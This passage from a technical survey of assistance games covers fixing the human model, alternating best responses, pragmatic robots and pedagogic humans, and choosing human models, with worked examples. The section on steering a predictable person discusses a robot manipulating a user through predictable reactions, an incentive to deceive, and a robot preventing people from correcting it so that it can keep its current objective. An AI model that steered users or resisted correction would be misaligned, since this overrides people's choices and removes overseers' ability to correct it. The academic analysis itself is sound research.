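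Fixing the human policy also removes the need to choose among equilibria. Several robot policies may still tie, but they all get the same expected reward with that human, so the designer can use any of them. Ties between jointly optimal pairs are more dangerous because the human and the robot can break them differently. Hadfield-Menell describes an extreme case in which a person uses their actions purely as a code to tell the robot what they have learned about a set of options. The pair can then learn as fast as possible, but it can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the actions differently. A designer who fixes the human policy still faces this uncertainty, and has to specify in the human model how many customers use each code.

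A designer can estimate a human model from recordings, but no recording shows how people would behave under a joint plan they have never heard of. Getting enough data is difficult because, as Shah points out, nobody can play a million training games, people differ from one another, and each person changes as they learn. He predicts that a robot trained with enough different people would coordinate well with people. On that view, the shortage of data is the main obstacle, and an imperfect human model takes the place of the missing people.

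Fixing the human policy makes a robot's success easier to measure. Each robot policy has a single score against π̂ᴴ, J(π̂ᴴ, πᴿ), so the designer can compare two robots by simulating many games. The designer can test the human model separately by checking how well it predicts actions it was not fitted to. The score of a joint optimal pair, by contrast, assumes that the human follows the pair's human policy, which a real person may not do. A robot that scores well against the human model may still do badly with a partner who behaves differently. Carroll and colleagues found that their planner got stuck in loops with an unfamiliar partner.

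Fixing the human policy saves little computation when both players see the whole state, because with the modified Bellman update of Malik and colleagues, a step of joint planning takes about as much computation as a step against a fixed human. It saves more when each player sees only part of the state. Finding an optimal pair of policies is then NEXP-hard in general, as Emmons and colleagues note, while finding the best response means solving an ordinary POMDP, as long as the person's internal state is small. A fixed human policy can also be a neural network that the solver samples from, which helps when there are too many goals for a table with one human action per goal. The Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Exact Bayesian updating over that many goals is also infeasible, so computing the robot's policy still requires approximation.

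A designer who fixes the human's policy as if the human were acting alone gives up the signalling that people could learn to do, which was very valuable in the cooking game.

### Can the robot steer a predictable person?

A planner that includes the human's policy in its transition function treats the person's reactions as part of the environment. If people agree to anything after the third reminder, the planner can keep reminding them to get their agreement. This is arguably a poor model of help, because a robot that predicts someone well enough can in effect choose their actions for them.

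The best reply is that steering the person increases the robot's reward only if it leads to an outcome that the person values more. The reward depends on θ, which the robot can't change. Getting Alice to say that she likes the pie brings no reward in itself, because her words are only evidence about what she wants. For reasons of this kind, Laidlaw and colleagues hold that assistance games remove incentives for deception. If its model of the human is correct, the robot also can't expect to push its own belief towards a convenient goal, because its average future belief equals its present one, whatever it does. In the pie example, Alice takes a lemon 24% of the time, which raises the probability of blueberry to 0.5. The other 76% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.24, so the average stays at 0.3.

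The human in a joint optimal pair is as predictable as one with a fixed policy, but also plays a best response to the robot, and so would refuse any push that lowered their reward. Real people go along with some of these pushes out of habit, and solving for both players would not make them harder to steer.

The reply depends on the game describing the person well. If Alice minds being pressured and the reward function counts only pies, the robot will ignore her objection. She may also not know θ yet. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still learning what they want while a robot helps them choose. A robot that decides which options someone gets to try affects what they will ask for later, and even a well-meaning robot can't avoid this influence. People must also be able to stop the robot. In Turner and colleagues' model, the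 person's announcement arrives whatever the robot does, so the robot gains nothing by blocking it, but they warn that in a shared environment a robot may prevent people from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective.

In Çelikok and colleagues' model, the robot proposes an action, and the person either allows it or overrides it for a small penalty. In one example, a person wants to eat at a vegan restaurant but gives in to temptation whenever they pass close to a doughnut shop. If a self-driving car takes the shortest route, the person will override it at the shop. A car that predicts this can take a detour that adds two steps, and the person may allow it because saving two steps isn't worth the penalty. The detour steers the person towards the meal they said they wanted, but this helps them only if the designer is right that the doughnut is a lapse and not a change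 of mind.

In this model, the person overrides the robot when its action looks worse than their own choice by more than the cost of overriding. The person also assumes that the robot will agree with them from the next step on. If an override costs 0.1, the robot's steering can therefore cause a loss of at most 0.1 per step, by the person's own estimate, without being overridden. Over twenty steps, these losses could add up to 2.

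## From expert demonstrations to equilibrium by alternating best responses

A designer can recover some of the signalling that an isolated expert leaves out by alternating best responses. Starting from the expert's policy, the designer computes the robot's best response, then the human's best response to that robot, then the robot's best response to the new human policy, and so on. Each step is a planning problem for one player, so the designer doesn't have to solve for both at once. If the policies stop changing, they form an equilibrium.

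Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked through a round of this in 2016, using the game in which the human wants paperclips and staples.

### The paperclip game in full

As before, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The expert makes two of whichever item is worth more. In the 2016 paper, the expert makes one of each only at θ = 1/2, where all the options are worth the same. The robot's best response is to make 90 of the item the expert made two of, or 50 of each if the expert made one of each.

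Now suppose a person knows that the robot will respond this way. Their own two items then determine everything the team makes:

| Human makes | Robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each is better than making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 ≈ 0.446. It is better than making two paperclips when θ < 51/92 ≈ 0.554. The person therefore makes one of each whenever θ is between these values, whereas the expert did so only at the midpoint, θ = 0.5. At θ = 0.49, for example, making one of each instead of two staples lowers the value of the person's own items from 1.02 to 1 but raises the value of the robot's from 45.9 to 50.

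With the expert, the team earns 69 on average, because θ averages 1/4 when the expert makes staples and 92 × 3/4 = 69, and the paperclip half is the mirror image. With the person who anticipates the robot, θ lies outside the interval 82 times in 92, and the team then earns 71.5 on average. Inside the interval it earns 51. The overall average is

(82/92) × 71.5 + (10/92) × 51 ≈ 69.27.

The gain is only 25/92, because θ rarely falls where the extra signal matters.

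The robot then has no reason to change its policy. After the human makes two staples, the robot's average estimate of θ is now 0.22 instead of 0.25, and making 90 staples is still its best response. After the human makes one of each, the estimate is 1/2, and making 50 of each is still best. The two policies are therefore an equilibrium, the best one in this game.

Theorem 3 of the 2016 paper states the general point. Write π^E for the expert's policy and br(π) for a best response to π. There are two-phase games like this one where

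br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E.

A robot designed to learn from expert demonstrations can therefore give its users a reason to stop demonstrating like experts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach the robot quickly rather than those that produce the highest reward.

The example depends on how the robot replies when the expert makes one of each. The expert does this only when θ is exactly 1/2, which has probability zero, so the reply has no effect on J. A solver could equally well return a robot that replies with 90 staples. The human would then gain nothing by making one of each, and the process would stop at J = 69. Adding a little noise to the expert's choices removes this ambiguity. If the expert makes Boltzmann errors, one of each is most likely when θ is near 1/2, and by symmetry the mean of θ given one of each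 is 1/2, so the robot's only best reply is 50 of each.

### Demonstrations that teach

In a larger game, computing the human's exact best response means planning over every belief the robot might form. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a shortcut for rewards that are weighted sums of features. In their navigation game, a human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, then the robot restarts from a random square and acts alone. Each feature is strongest at a known point on the grid and fades with distance. The vector θ contains the weights, each between −1 and 1.

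A robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning in effect tries to reproduce the feature totals it has observed. The simulated human therefore works out φ_θ, the totals the robot would expect to see on average from someone with weights θ. It then picks the path τ that maximises

θ · φ(τ) − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) holds the path's own feature totals. The number η determines how much reward the human will give up to make the path informative.

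On one map with two good areas, the expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns about little else. The teaching path visits both. The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random settings of θ and measured the robot's regret, which is how much less it earns than it would if it knew θ. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages in his thesis:

| Number of features | Regret after expert's path | Regret after teaching path |
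|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 4.3 |

With ten features, regret fell by almost three quarters, but the distance between the robot's estimate of the weights and the true weights θ fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. The teaching path gave the robot enough information to act well, which was much less than it would have needed to learn all of θ.

The robot's learning algorithm also has a setting for how close to optimal it expects the human to be, and teaching worked best at intermediate values. At the low extreme, the robot treats the path as random and learns nothing from it. At the high extreme, it expects only the best path for each θ, and because many values of θ share the same best path, the human cannot show the robot which of them is right. A robot that allows for some error can learn from smaller differences between paths.

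The human in this experiment was a program. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026; first presented in 2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people change their behaviour in the same way. Their model of a teacher has the same two layers. An observer infers the reward function R from a path by assuming that the demonstrator is simply doing the task, and the teacher picks a path with probability proportional to

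P(R | path)^α,

the observer's resulting belief in the true reward function, raised to a power that sets how strongly the teacher favours the clearest paths.

Sixty people took part in the first experiment, on a grid with three possible goals. The researchers paid one group for reaching the goal and told the other to show a partner where it was, with a bonus that depended on the partner's success. For two of the goals, approaching from one particular direction distinguished the goal better from the others. The showing group used that direction in 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the group that was only doing the task. The showing group did this even though stepping on the goal already revealed its location.

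In the second experiment, another sixty people crossed a grid on which some colours of tile were safe and others lost them points. Those who were showing the task took detours over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and sometimes walked in loops between them. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned the rewards more accurately from these paths than from those of people just doing the task, although it assumed that everyone was just doing it.

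This supports the step from an expert to a teaching human and suggests that even an unchanged robot can benefit. But people in the experiments were told to teach, so the results don't show how often users would do so unprompted.

### Why the process stops

Let π₀ᴴ be the expert's policy, π₁ᴿ the robot's best response to it, π₁ᴴ the human's best response to π₁ᴿ, and so on. Then

J(π₀ᴴ, π₁ᴿ) ≤ J(π₁ᴴ, π₁ᴿ) ≤ J(π₁ᴴ, π₂ᴿ) ≤ …

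Every inequality holds because the player whose turn it is could have kept the old policy, so a best response does at least as well. Both players receive the same reward, so any change that helps one also helps the other. This argument fails in a competitive game, where alternating best responses can cycle forever, as they do in rock-paper-scissors.

Even if J never falls, the players might keep switching between equally good pairs of policies. This can't happen if a player changes policy only when the change strictly raises J. If the game has finitely many states, actions, values of θ and steps, each player has finitely many deterministic policies and can always find a best response among them. Every change raises J, so no pair can occur twice and the changes must eventually stop. The final pair is an equilibrium.

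*Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) proves the result this way for players with limited memory in games that never end. JESP (Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies) is a 2003 algorithm that alternates best responses in general Dec-POMDPs. It is appealing because it replaces one very hard problem with a series of easier ones.

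In an assistance game, finding the robot's best response to a fixed human policy means solving an ordinary assistance POMDP. The human's best response is easier to find if both players see the state, because nothing relevant is hidden from the human. Alternation is most useful when the joint problem is too large to solve exactly, or when each player sees only part of the state.

### Where it stops

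The proof guarantees an equilibrium but not a good one. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, show how much depends on the starting point. Two players each choose *a* or *b*. They earn 2 if both choose *a*, 6 if both choose *b*, and −10 if they differ. Suppose each starts out choosing *a* 90% of the time. For the player who moves first,

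- *a* earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8;
- *b* earns −0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = −8.4.

That player switches to always playing *a*, the partner does the same, and their payoff is 2. If each instead starts by playing *a* 10% of the time, the same calculation leads both to *b* and a payoff of 6. The first player plays *b* whenever the partner's probability of playing *a* is below 4/7.

Sinha and colleagues make the players optimistic at first. Their algorithm scores an action with uncertain payoff X by

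(1/λ) log E[exp(λX)],

which gives high payoffs extra weight when λ is positive. It then lowers λ gradually, so that by the end the players maximise the ordinary average. With λ = 1 and the unfavourable start, *b* scores 3.7 and *a* only 1.9, so the first player moves to *b* and the partner follows. The ordinary J can fall along the way. In this example it is −8.4 after the first move and 6 after the second. That does no harm inside a solver, where nobody experiences the intermediate policies.

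Both the plain and the optimistic method fail in the button game. An expert acting alone gains nothing from pressing either button, so it has no reason to prefer one. If the expert presses at random, the robot learns nothing and every robot policy has an expected reward of 1/2. If the solver then picks the robot policy that always brings tea, the pair stays in the uninformative equilibrium. Optimism doesn't help because every choice available to either player gives the same even chance of a reward of 1 or 0.

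In the paperclip game, by contrast, the items the expert makes have value in themselves, so even an expert who ignores the robot reveals something about θ. Alternating best responses can amplify information that the expert's behaviour already contains. If it contains none at the start, whether any appears later depends on how the solver breaks ties.

In the button game, alternating best responses can improve on a random start. Suppose the solver draws the human's initial policy at random, so that the human presses red with probability *x* when they want tea and *y* when they want coffee. Unless *x* and *y* are equal, one interpretation of the buttons is better than the other. The robot adopts it, and the pair earns 1/2 + |*x* − *y*|/2. The human then follows it without errors, and the pair earns 1.

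You et al. restart their algorithm from many random policies for a similar reason, and note that unlimited restarts are certain to find a global optimum. In the button game, though, half of the random starts lead to each code, and the solver scores both codes equally. It is better to start from a record of what people do. If they press red for tea 80% of the time, the robot learns to treat red as meaning tea, and the human's best response is to follow the same code without mistakes. Alternating best responses from there leads to a joint optimum that real users already partly follow.

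### Pragmatic robots and pedagogic humans

The alternation also has a psychological interpretation. A literal robot interprets the human's actions as if no robot were learning from them. A pedagogic human knows this and chooses actions partly for what the robot will infer. A pragmatic robot, in turn, expects the human to choose actions this way. The term "pragmatic" comes from linguistics, where a pragmatic listener considers why the speaker chose those words and not others.

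Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, wanted an equilibrium of this kind for people who make mistakes. In their version, the human sees the robot's action before choosing their own. Let Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) be the total the team can expect if the robot believes b and the players take those actions. Two equations describe how they understand each other:

π(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)),

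b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) π(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ).

The first is the Boltzmann model of human error, applied to the team's total, and the second is the robot's usual belief update. The robot then takes the action with the highest expected Q.

These equations are circular. The value of an action depends on how well the robot will help afterwards, which depends on what the robot infers from the action. That inference depends on how likely the human would be to take the action under each θ, which depends on the action's value. Fisac and colleagues look for values and beliefs that satisfy both equations, working backwards from the last step as in value iteration. They adapted the idea from a 2014 model of teaching by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, in which the teacher wants the learner to believe the truth. Here the human wants a good outcome instead, and teaches only as far as teaching helps.

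They illustrate the difference between a literal and a pragmatic robot with a cooking game. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped tomatoes, toasted bread and chopped spinach. Only the robot can purée or toast. The human wants soup, but the robot initially believes the human probably wants salad. On the second turn the human waits. A literal robot does not infer from this that the human wants soup, and the meal fails. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach by now, and it starts on the soup. The outcomes differ only because the two robots interpret the same human behavior differently.

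They then solved games with four recipes and compared how often each pair made the right dish:

| Human's precision | Expert with literal robot | Pedagogic human with pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No errors | 71% | 100% |

A fairly error-prone pedagogic human did about as well as a perfect expert. As in the later tests by Malik and colleagues, each robot played with the kind of human it expected, so the table shows the value of changing both players together.

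Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their equations may have more than one solution, as with the two codes in the button game. They expect people to use focal points to settle such cases, but they leave the question open.

Noise also changes where alternation leads. The proof that J never falls needs exact best responses, and a person who makes errors does not give one. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, studied a standard model of conversation in which a speaker and a listener reason about each other in turn. The speaker picks a message with probability proportional to the listener's belief in the right meaning, raised to the power α. Many researchers had assumed that more rounds of this reasoning always improve communication. Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that each round instead raises a sum of two terms,

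(randomness of the speaker's choices) + α × (expected success),

so success itself can fall if randomness rises enough to make up for it.

In the button game, suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that red means tea and 80% sure that blue means coffee, which is odds of 4 to 1. After one round, in which the human responds to the robot and the robot updates on the human's new policy, the odds are 4^α to 1. After two rounds they are 4^(α²) to 1. If α is 1.2, the robot is 97% sure after five rounds. If α is 0.9, it is only 69% sure after five rounds, and with more rounds it drifts towards 50%. Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that α = 1 separates these two outcomes for any number of equally likely meanings, as long as there are as many messages as meanings, messages cost nothing, and no message rules out a meaning.

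They also compared the model with data from an online experiment in which people had to guess which object a one-word description referred to. The standard model fitted best with α = 0.9 and a single round, and fitted worse with many more rounds. A designer who wants to predict people may therefore do better by stopping after a round or two than by continuing to equilibrium.

### One more round, with building blocks

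Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stop deliberately after the pragmatic robot and ask when that is enough. In their example, a human and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes from four blocks. The human's first block reveals nothing, and the robot puts the second on top of it. The human then places the third block, and the robot, having seen where it went, places the last. One shape, called "wide" here, needs both remaining blocks at the side. The other, "tall", needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1:

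| Human's block | Robot's block | Reward if the goal is wide | Reward if the goal is tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

Let *b* be the robot's initial probability that the human wants the wide shape. An expert who wants it always places a block at the side. An expert who wants the tall shape finds both positions equally good and picks one at random. When a literal robot sees a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape becomes

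b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

This is the highest the robot's belief in the wide shape can go, because the formula assumes that the expert never errs, and no other placement would be stronger evidence for the wide shape. The robot places its block at the side only if its belief is above 1/2, which requires *b* to be above 1/3. If *b* is 0.2, its belief rises only to 1/3, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the tall shape and adds the missing block at the side, so the human can't get the wide shape whatever they do.

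The next step is to let the human respond, but at *b* = 0.2 an exact best response does not improve the human's reward. The literal robot always finishes the tall shape, so either move gives the human the same reward, 0 if they want the wide shape and 2 if they want the tall one. The expert and the literal robot are therefore already in equilibrium, with an expected reward of 1.6 out of a possible 2.

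Lazarski and Fernández Fisac get past this by having the human plan for a literal robot that sometimes slips, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(βᴿ × expected reward). With βᴿ = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the robot puts its block at the side 34% of the time after seeing one there, although it thinks the top is better. After seeing a block on top, it wrongly adds another on top only 12% of the time, because it is then sure of the goal. The human's expected rewards are now:

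| Human wants | Side | Top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall | 1.32 | 1.76 |

After one further round, the human's choices are no longer tied. A human who wants the wide shape places a block at the side, and one who wants the tall shape places it on top. A pragmatic robot that expects this learns the goal from a single block, whatever its initial belief, so the pair earns the full reward of 2, above the earlier limit.

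The slips make the calculation work, but they are a doubtful explanation of how people would come to behave this way. With βᴿ = 1, someone who wants the tall shape gains 0.44 by choosing the top, and a human with a precision of about 7 would do so 95% of the time. With βᴿ = 10, the robot almost never slips, so the gain shrinks to about 0.0025 and the human would need a precision of more than 1,100 to choose the top as often. A real person would not notice a difference that small. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac recognise the problem and derive how fast the human's precision must grow as the robot's does. They tested their method in simulation, without human participants.

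Their theorem gives two conditions under which the pedagogic human and the pragmatic robot form an optimal pair for the whole game, once both are perfectly precise:

- Every goal has its own signals. An action that is best for a pedagogic human with one goal is never best for a pedagogic human with another.
- The signals are free. After any of them, the team can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

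The proof is short. The first action identifies the goal, so from then on the players act as a fully informed team would, and the second condition ensures that they have lost no reward by that point. Their policies are therefore optimal, since no pair can do better than a fully informed team. Once the solver has computed the reward a fully informed team would get, checking the conditions at a given state and belief takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of human and robot actions.

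The conditions are demanding, since there must be at least as many human actions as goals. The paperclip game meets neither condition, because it has three actions for infinitely many values of θ and a small loss of reward at θ = 0.49. Alternation still reaches the optimum in this game, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

The block game also has the advantage of a single optimal pair of policies, which the theorem does not guarantee in other games. To earn 2 for the wide shape, both players must place their blocks at the side, so the robot has to answer a side block with a side block. A human who wants the tall shape must then choose the top, and the robot must answer that with a side block as well. Any other pair, randomised or not, earns less than 2 for at least one goal. The button game has two optimal codes, and the method correctly reports that it can't select one. The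 first condition fails there because an expert presses at random, a literal robot responds to both buttons in the same way, and each button is therefore equally good for either drink.

In the optimal pair, the robot places its block at the side whatever the human does. Both shapes need a block there, so the robot can place that one and let the human's block determine the shape. The pragmatic robot becomes certain of the shape after observing the human's action, but it would have acted the same way without observing it. The example therefore shows the limit on what a literal robot can infer better than it shows the value of pragmatic inference.

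This robot also relies on people who want the tall shape to put their block on top. If they choose at random, as the expert does, the expected reward at *b* = 0.2 is 1.2, compared with 1.6 for the literal robot. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) analyses this kind of risk in general. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot leaves the human more control over the outcome even if the model of the human is wrong. They are right in one respect in the block game, because a person who has worked out what the robot does can get either shape, whereas nobody can get the wide shape with the literal robot when *b* is below 1/3.

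## Choosing a human model, and what a wrong one costs

To compute a best response, the designer has to write down a human model π̂ᴴ. The robot can do badly if that model is wrong, for example if it expects people to teach it and they don't. The simplest models need almost no data about people, while more realistic ones need recordings, psychological evidence or time with the user.

### Perfect and nearly perfect choosers

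The simplest model, exact optimality, assumes that the person always takes the best action for their goal and picks at random when several tie. It needs only the rules of the game and the reward function. However, a single slip can make the robot rule out the person's true goal. If someone who wants tea presses the coffee button by accident, Bayes' rule gives tea a probability of zero, and no later evidence can raise it. If they then press the tea button, the robot has ruled out every goal.

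Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes but makes costly ones rarer:

π̂ᴴ(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ)).

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the person can expect after action a, and the sum runs over all the actions available. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 1 and 0:

| β | Chance of the action worth 2 | Worth 1 | Worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
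| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |

The designer only has to estimate β, and can do so from a modest number of choices by people whose goals are known. In the button game with labelled buttons, the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so people who press the right button 80% of the time have a β of ln 4, or about 1.39.

If the designer sets β to 4 instead, the robot still guesses the right drink as often, but one press makes it 98% sure when it should be 80% sure. This overconfidence matters if there is a safe alternative. If the robot can bring a tray of both drinks, worth 0.9, it should do so, but it brings one drink and earns 0.8 on average.

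The formula's predictions also depend on how the designer lists the actions. Adding a second coffee button that does the same thing as the first lowers the predicted chance that this tea drinker presses "tea" from 80% to 67%, although the person hasn't changed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this problem in their block game by treating equivalent placements as a single action.

A robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. If a cup was hiding the tea button, the person pressing "coffee" reveals nothing about which drink they wanted, but a robot that thinks they saw both buttons becomes 80% sure they wanted coffee. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies such errors. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that these errors can be catastrophic in some cases.

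A more basic weakness is that the Boltzmann model draws a new error at every step, whereas people often repeat the same mistake.

### Models with named biases

A designer can model repeated mistakes by assuming that people choose sensibly but have a specific flaw. A short-sighted person, for example, acts as if later rewards counted for less than they do. The designer needs evidence that the bias matters in the task and a way to estimate its strength in each user.

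De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, built an assistant that infers a user's bias and reward together while it gives advice. In one simulated task, users plan a day trip by choosing from 100 sights. About half of the users had an anchoring bias and would not consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. After 11 interactions, the assistant that inferred this bias did significantly better than both an assistant that assumed every user had it and one that assumed no user did.

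In their other task, the user manages a shop's stock and systematically overestimates or underestimates demand. Users earned 123.7 on average without help and 185.5 with advice. A system that first watched the user and then took over earned 165.6, and one that knew the true reward from the start earned 187.6. Users can also ignore bad advice. But the simulated users behaved as the assistant's model described, apart from the values it had to infer, so De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when the model itself is wrong.

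In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) modelled forgetfulness. Their simulated user sees an object in a maze and has to remember it and walk to the matching exit. The user always takes the best action given what they remember, but the memory may be wrong. From under 100 steps of the user's behaviour, the method estimated how fast their memory decayed. An assistant can use this estimate to decide whether a hint is enough or the user needs to be told what to do. The method requires the assistant to know how the maze works, what the user has seen, and that the flaw is memory decay.

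Without knowledge of how a person's choices relate to their reward function, more data may not help. Someone who always does what is best under one reward function behaves exactly like someone who always does what is worst under the opposite one. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that a preference for simple explanations does not solve this problem.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved a related limit for users who learn by trial and error. Suppose a user mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that works 40% of the time then seems to work 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time. An observer who sees only the user's choices can never distinguish this user from an unbiased one whose options really succeed at the higher rates. This is consistent with the result of Zhu and colleagues, whose assistant also sees what the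 user sees and knows how the environment works.

Experiments can reveal some biases that passive observation cannot. A user with confirmation bias discounts bad results more heavily the more confident they are. Biechy and colleagues show that if such a user is confident enough in an option, an experimenter can expose the bias by making that option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while the biased user keeps choosing it. The test may not work for biases that don't depend on the user's beliefs. It also requires making the user's choices fail on purpose, which is easier to justify in a study with volunteers than in a product.

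### Imitation, and updating the model during use

With imitation, the designer doesn't have to name the biases. The designer trains a network on recordings of people to predict their actions, as Carroll and colleagues did for Overcooked, and the network copies people's behavior, including their mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, point out that this works only if the designer can collect a lot of data in the setting where the robot will be used.

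In an assistance game, the recordings must also include what each person wanted, because the model has to predict actions separately for each θ. Experimenters can assign goals, but people's own goals are harder to record. An imitation model may also fail in situations missing from the recordings, including those that arise only once a robot is helping. Laidlaw and colleagues later compared eight human models in Minecraft, where collecting enough recordings is especially hard.

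Laidlaw and Dragan instead start with a probability distribution over whole policies and update it as they watch the user. Suppose two pots in a kitchen are equally good. A Boltzmann model gives the top pot a 50% chance every time, even after the person has used it five times in a row. Now suppose each person has their own fixed probability of using the top pot, and all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely at first. After someone uses the top pot five times in a row, the predicted chance that they use it again is 6/7, or about 86%.

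Their method matched imitation at predicting human behaviour and supporting collaboration, with far less data. It adapts within a single session, but it has to make its first predictions with little information about the user. It can also adapt only to policies that have nonzero probability under the initial distribution.

Some people are themselves still learning what they like, and a model that treats them as experts can be worse than no model. Hadfield-Menell simulated people who chose among four options with unknown success rates, and had a robot infer those rates from five choices. The scores below measure how much probability the robot ended up giving to the true rates, on a logarithmic scale where its initial belief scores 0:

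| How the person chooses | Robot with the right model | Robot that assumes an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the best option so far | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Takes each option as often as it seems likely to be best (Thompson sampling) | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Favours options that might turn out well (upper credible limit) | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Plans exploration optimally (Gittins index) | 0.94 | 0.20 |

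In the three cases with negative scores, the robot would have done better to ignore the person's choices.

### Should the robot expect to be taught?

The designer must also decide whether to model the person as literal or pedagogic. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan showed in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that modeling a pedagogic person as literal is never worse than modeling a literal person as pedagogic.

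Let H₀ be the literal human and R₀ the literal robot, which is a best response to H₀. Let H₁ be the pedagogic human, who adapts to R₀, and R₁ the pragmatic robot, which is a best response to H₁. Then

J(H₀, R₁) ≤ J(H₀, R₀) ≤ J(H₁, R₀) ≤ J(H₁, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₀ is a best response to H₀. The second holds because the pedagogic human changes behaviour only in ways that do at least as well with R₀. The third holds because R₁ is a best response to H₁. The proof works for any common-payoff game, and the human doesn't have to find an exact best response.

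So a pragmatic robot with a literal human never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human. This doesn't settle which robot to build, because the designer chooses the robot but not the human. In the block game, when the robot initially thinks the wide shape has a 20% chance, the four pairs earn:

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal robot** | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **Pragmatic robot** | 1.2 | 2.0 |

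The pragmatic robot gains 0.4 with a pedagogic human and loses 0.4 with a literal one, so it is the better choice if more than half of users are pedagogic. In other games, the break-even share depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss.

The loss arises because a pragmatic robot infers too much from ordinary behaviour. In an example from Milli and Dragan, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the grass is allowed and then sees the person take the pavement, a literal robot lowers that chance to one in three. A pragmatic robot becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, and if the person is literal, it is wrong one time in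 three.

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on recordings of people from the experiment by Ho and colleagues in which each of three tile colours was either safe or lost points. The robots therefore had to pick the right reward function out of eight. The pragmatic robot was less accurate than the literal one with people who were just doing the task. It was also slightly less accurate with people who had been asked to teach, but that difference was not statistically significant. This was unexpected because the pragmatic robot used a model of teaching from cognitive science, with settings chosen to match these same recordings.

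Milli and Dragan's explanation is that people asked to teach don't always do so. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When they simulated a group with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

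This explains only part of the result, since the pragmatic robot still beat the literal one in the simulation. Real people must also have departed from the model in other ways that hurt the pragmatic robot more than the literal one. A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people much better, but giving it to the pragmatic robot did not make the robot more accurate.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied in 2026 that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to human cues, and so gives people more control even if its model of them is wrong, as it does in the block game.

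Milli and Dragan measure how well a robot does with the way people actually behave, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask what a person could achieve by behaving differently. The second question matters more if users have time to learn how the robot works. But the claim about control rests on a mathematical analysis and a simulated block game, while the evidence for the literal robot includes data from real people.

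*Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) provides some human evidence in favour of pragmatic systems. People monitoring a simulated, time-critical task could work out what alerts meant when they left some things unsaid, and they preferred this system. But the machine sent the signals and the person interpreted them, whereas a pragmatic robot in an assistance game relies on people to choose informative actions.

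In the cooking game tests described earlier, pairs succeeded far more often when the simulated human signalled than when the human acted as if alone. Errors also did less harm when the human signalled, lowering the success rate by only about two percentage points.

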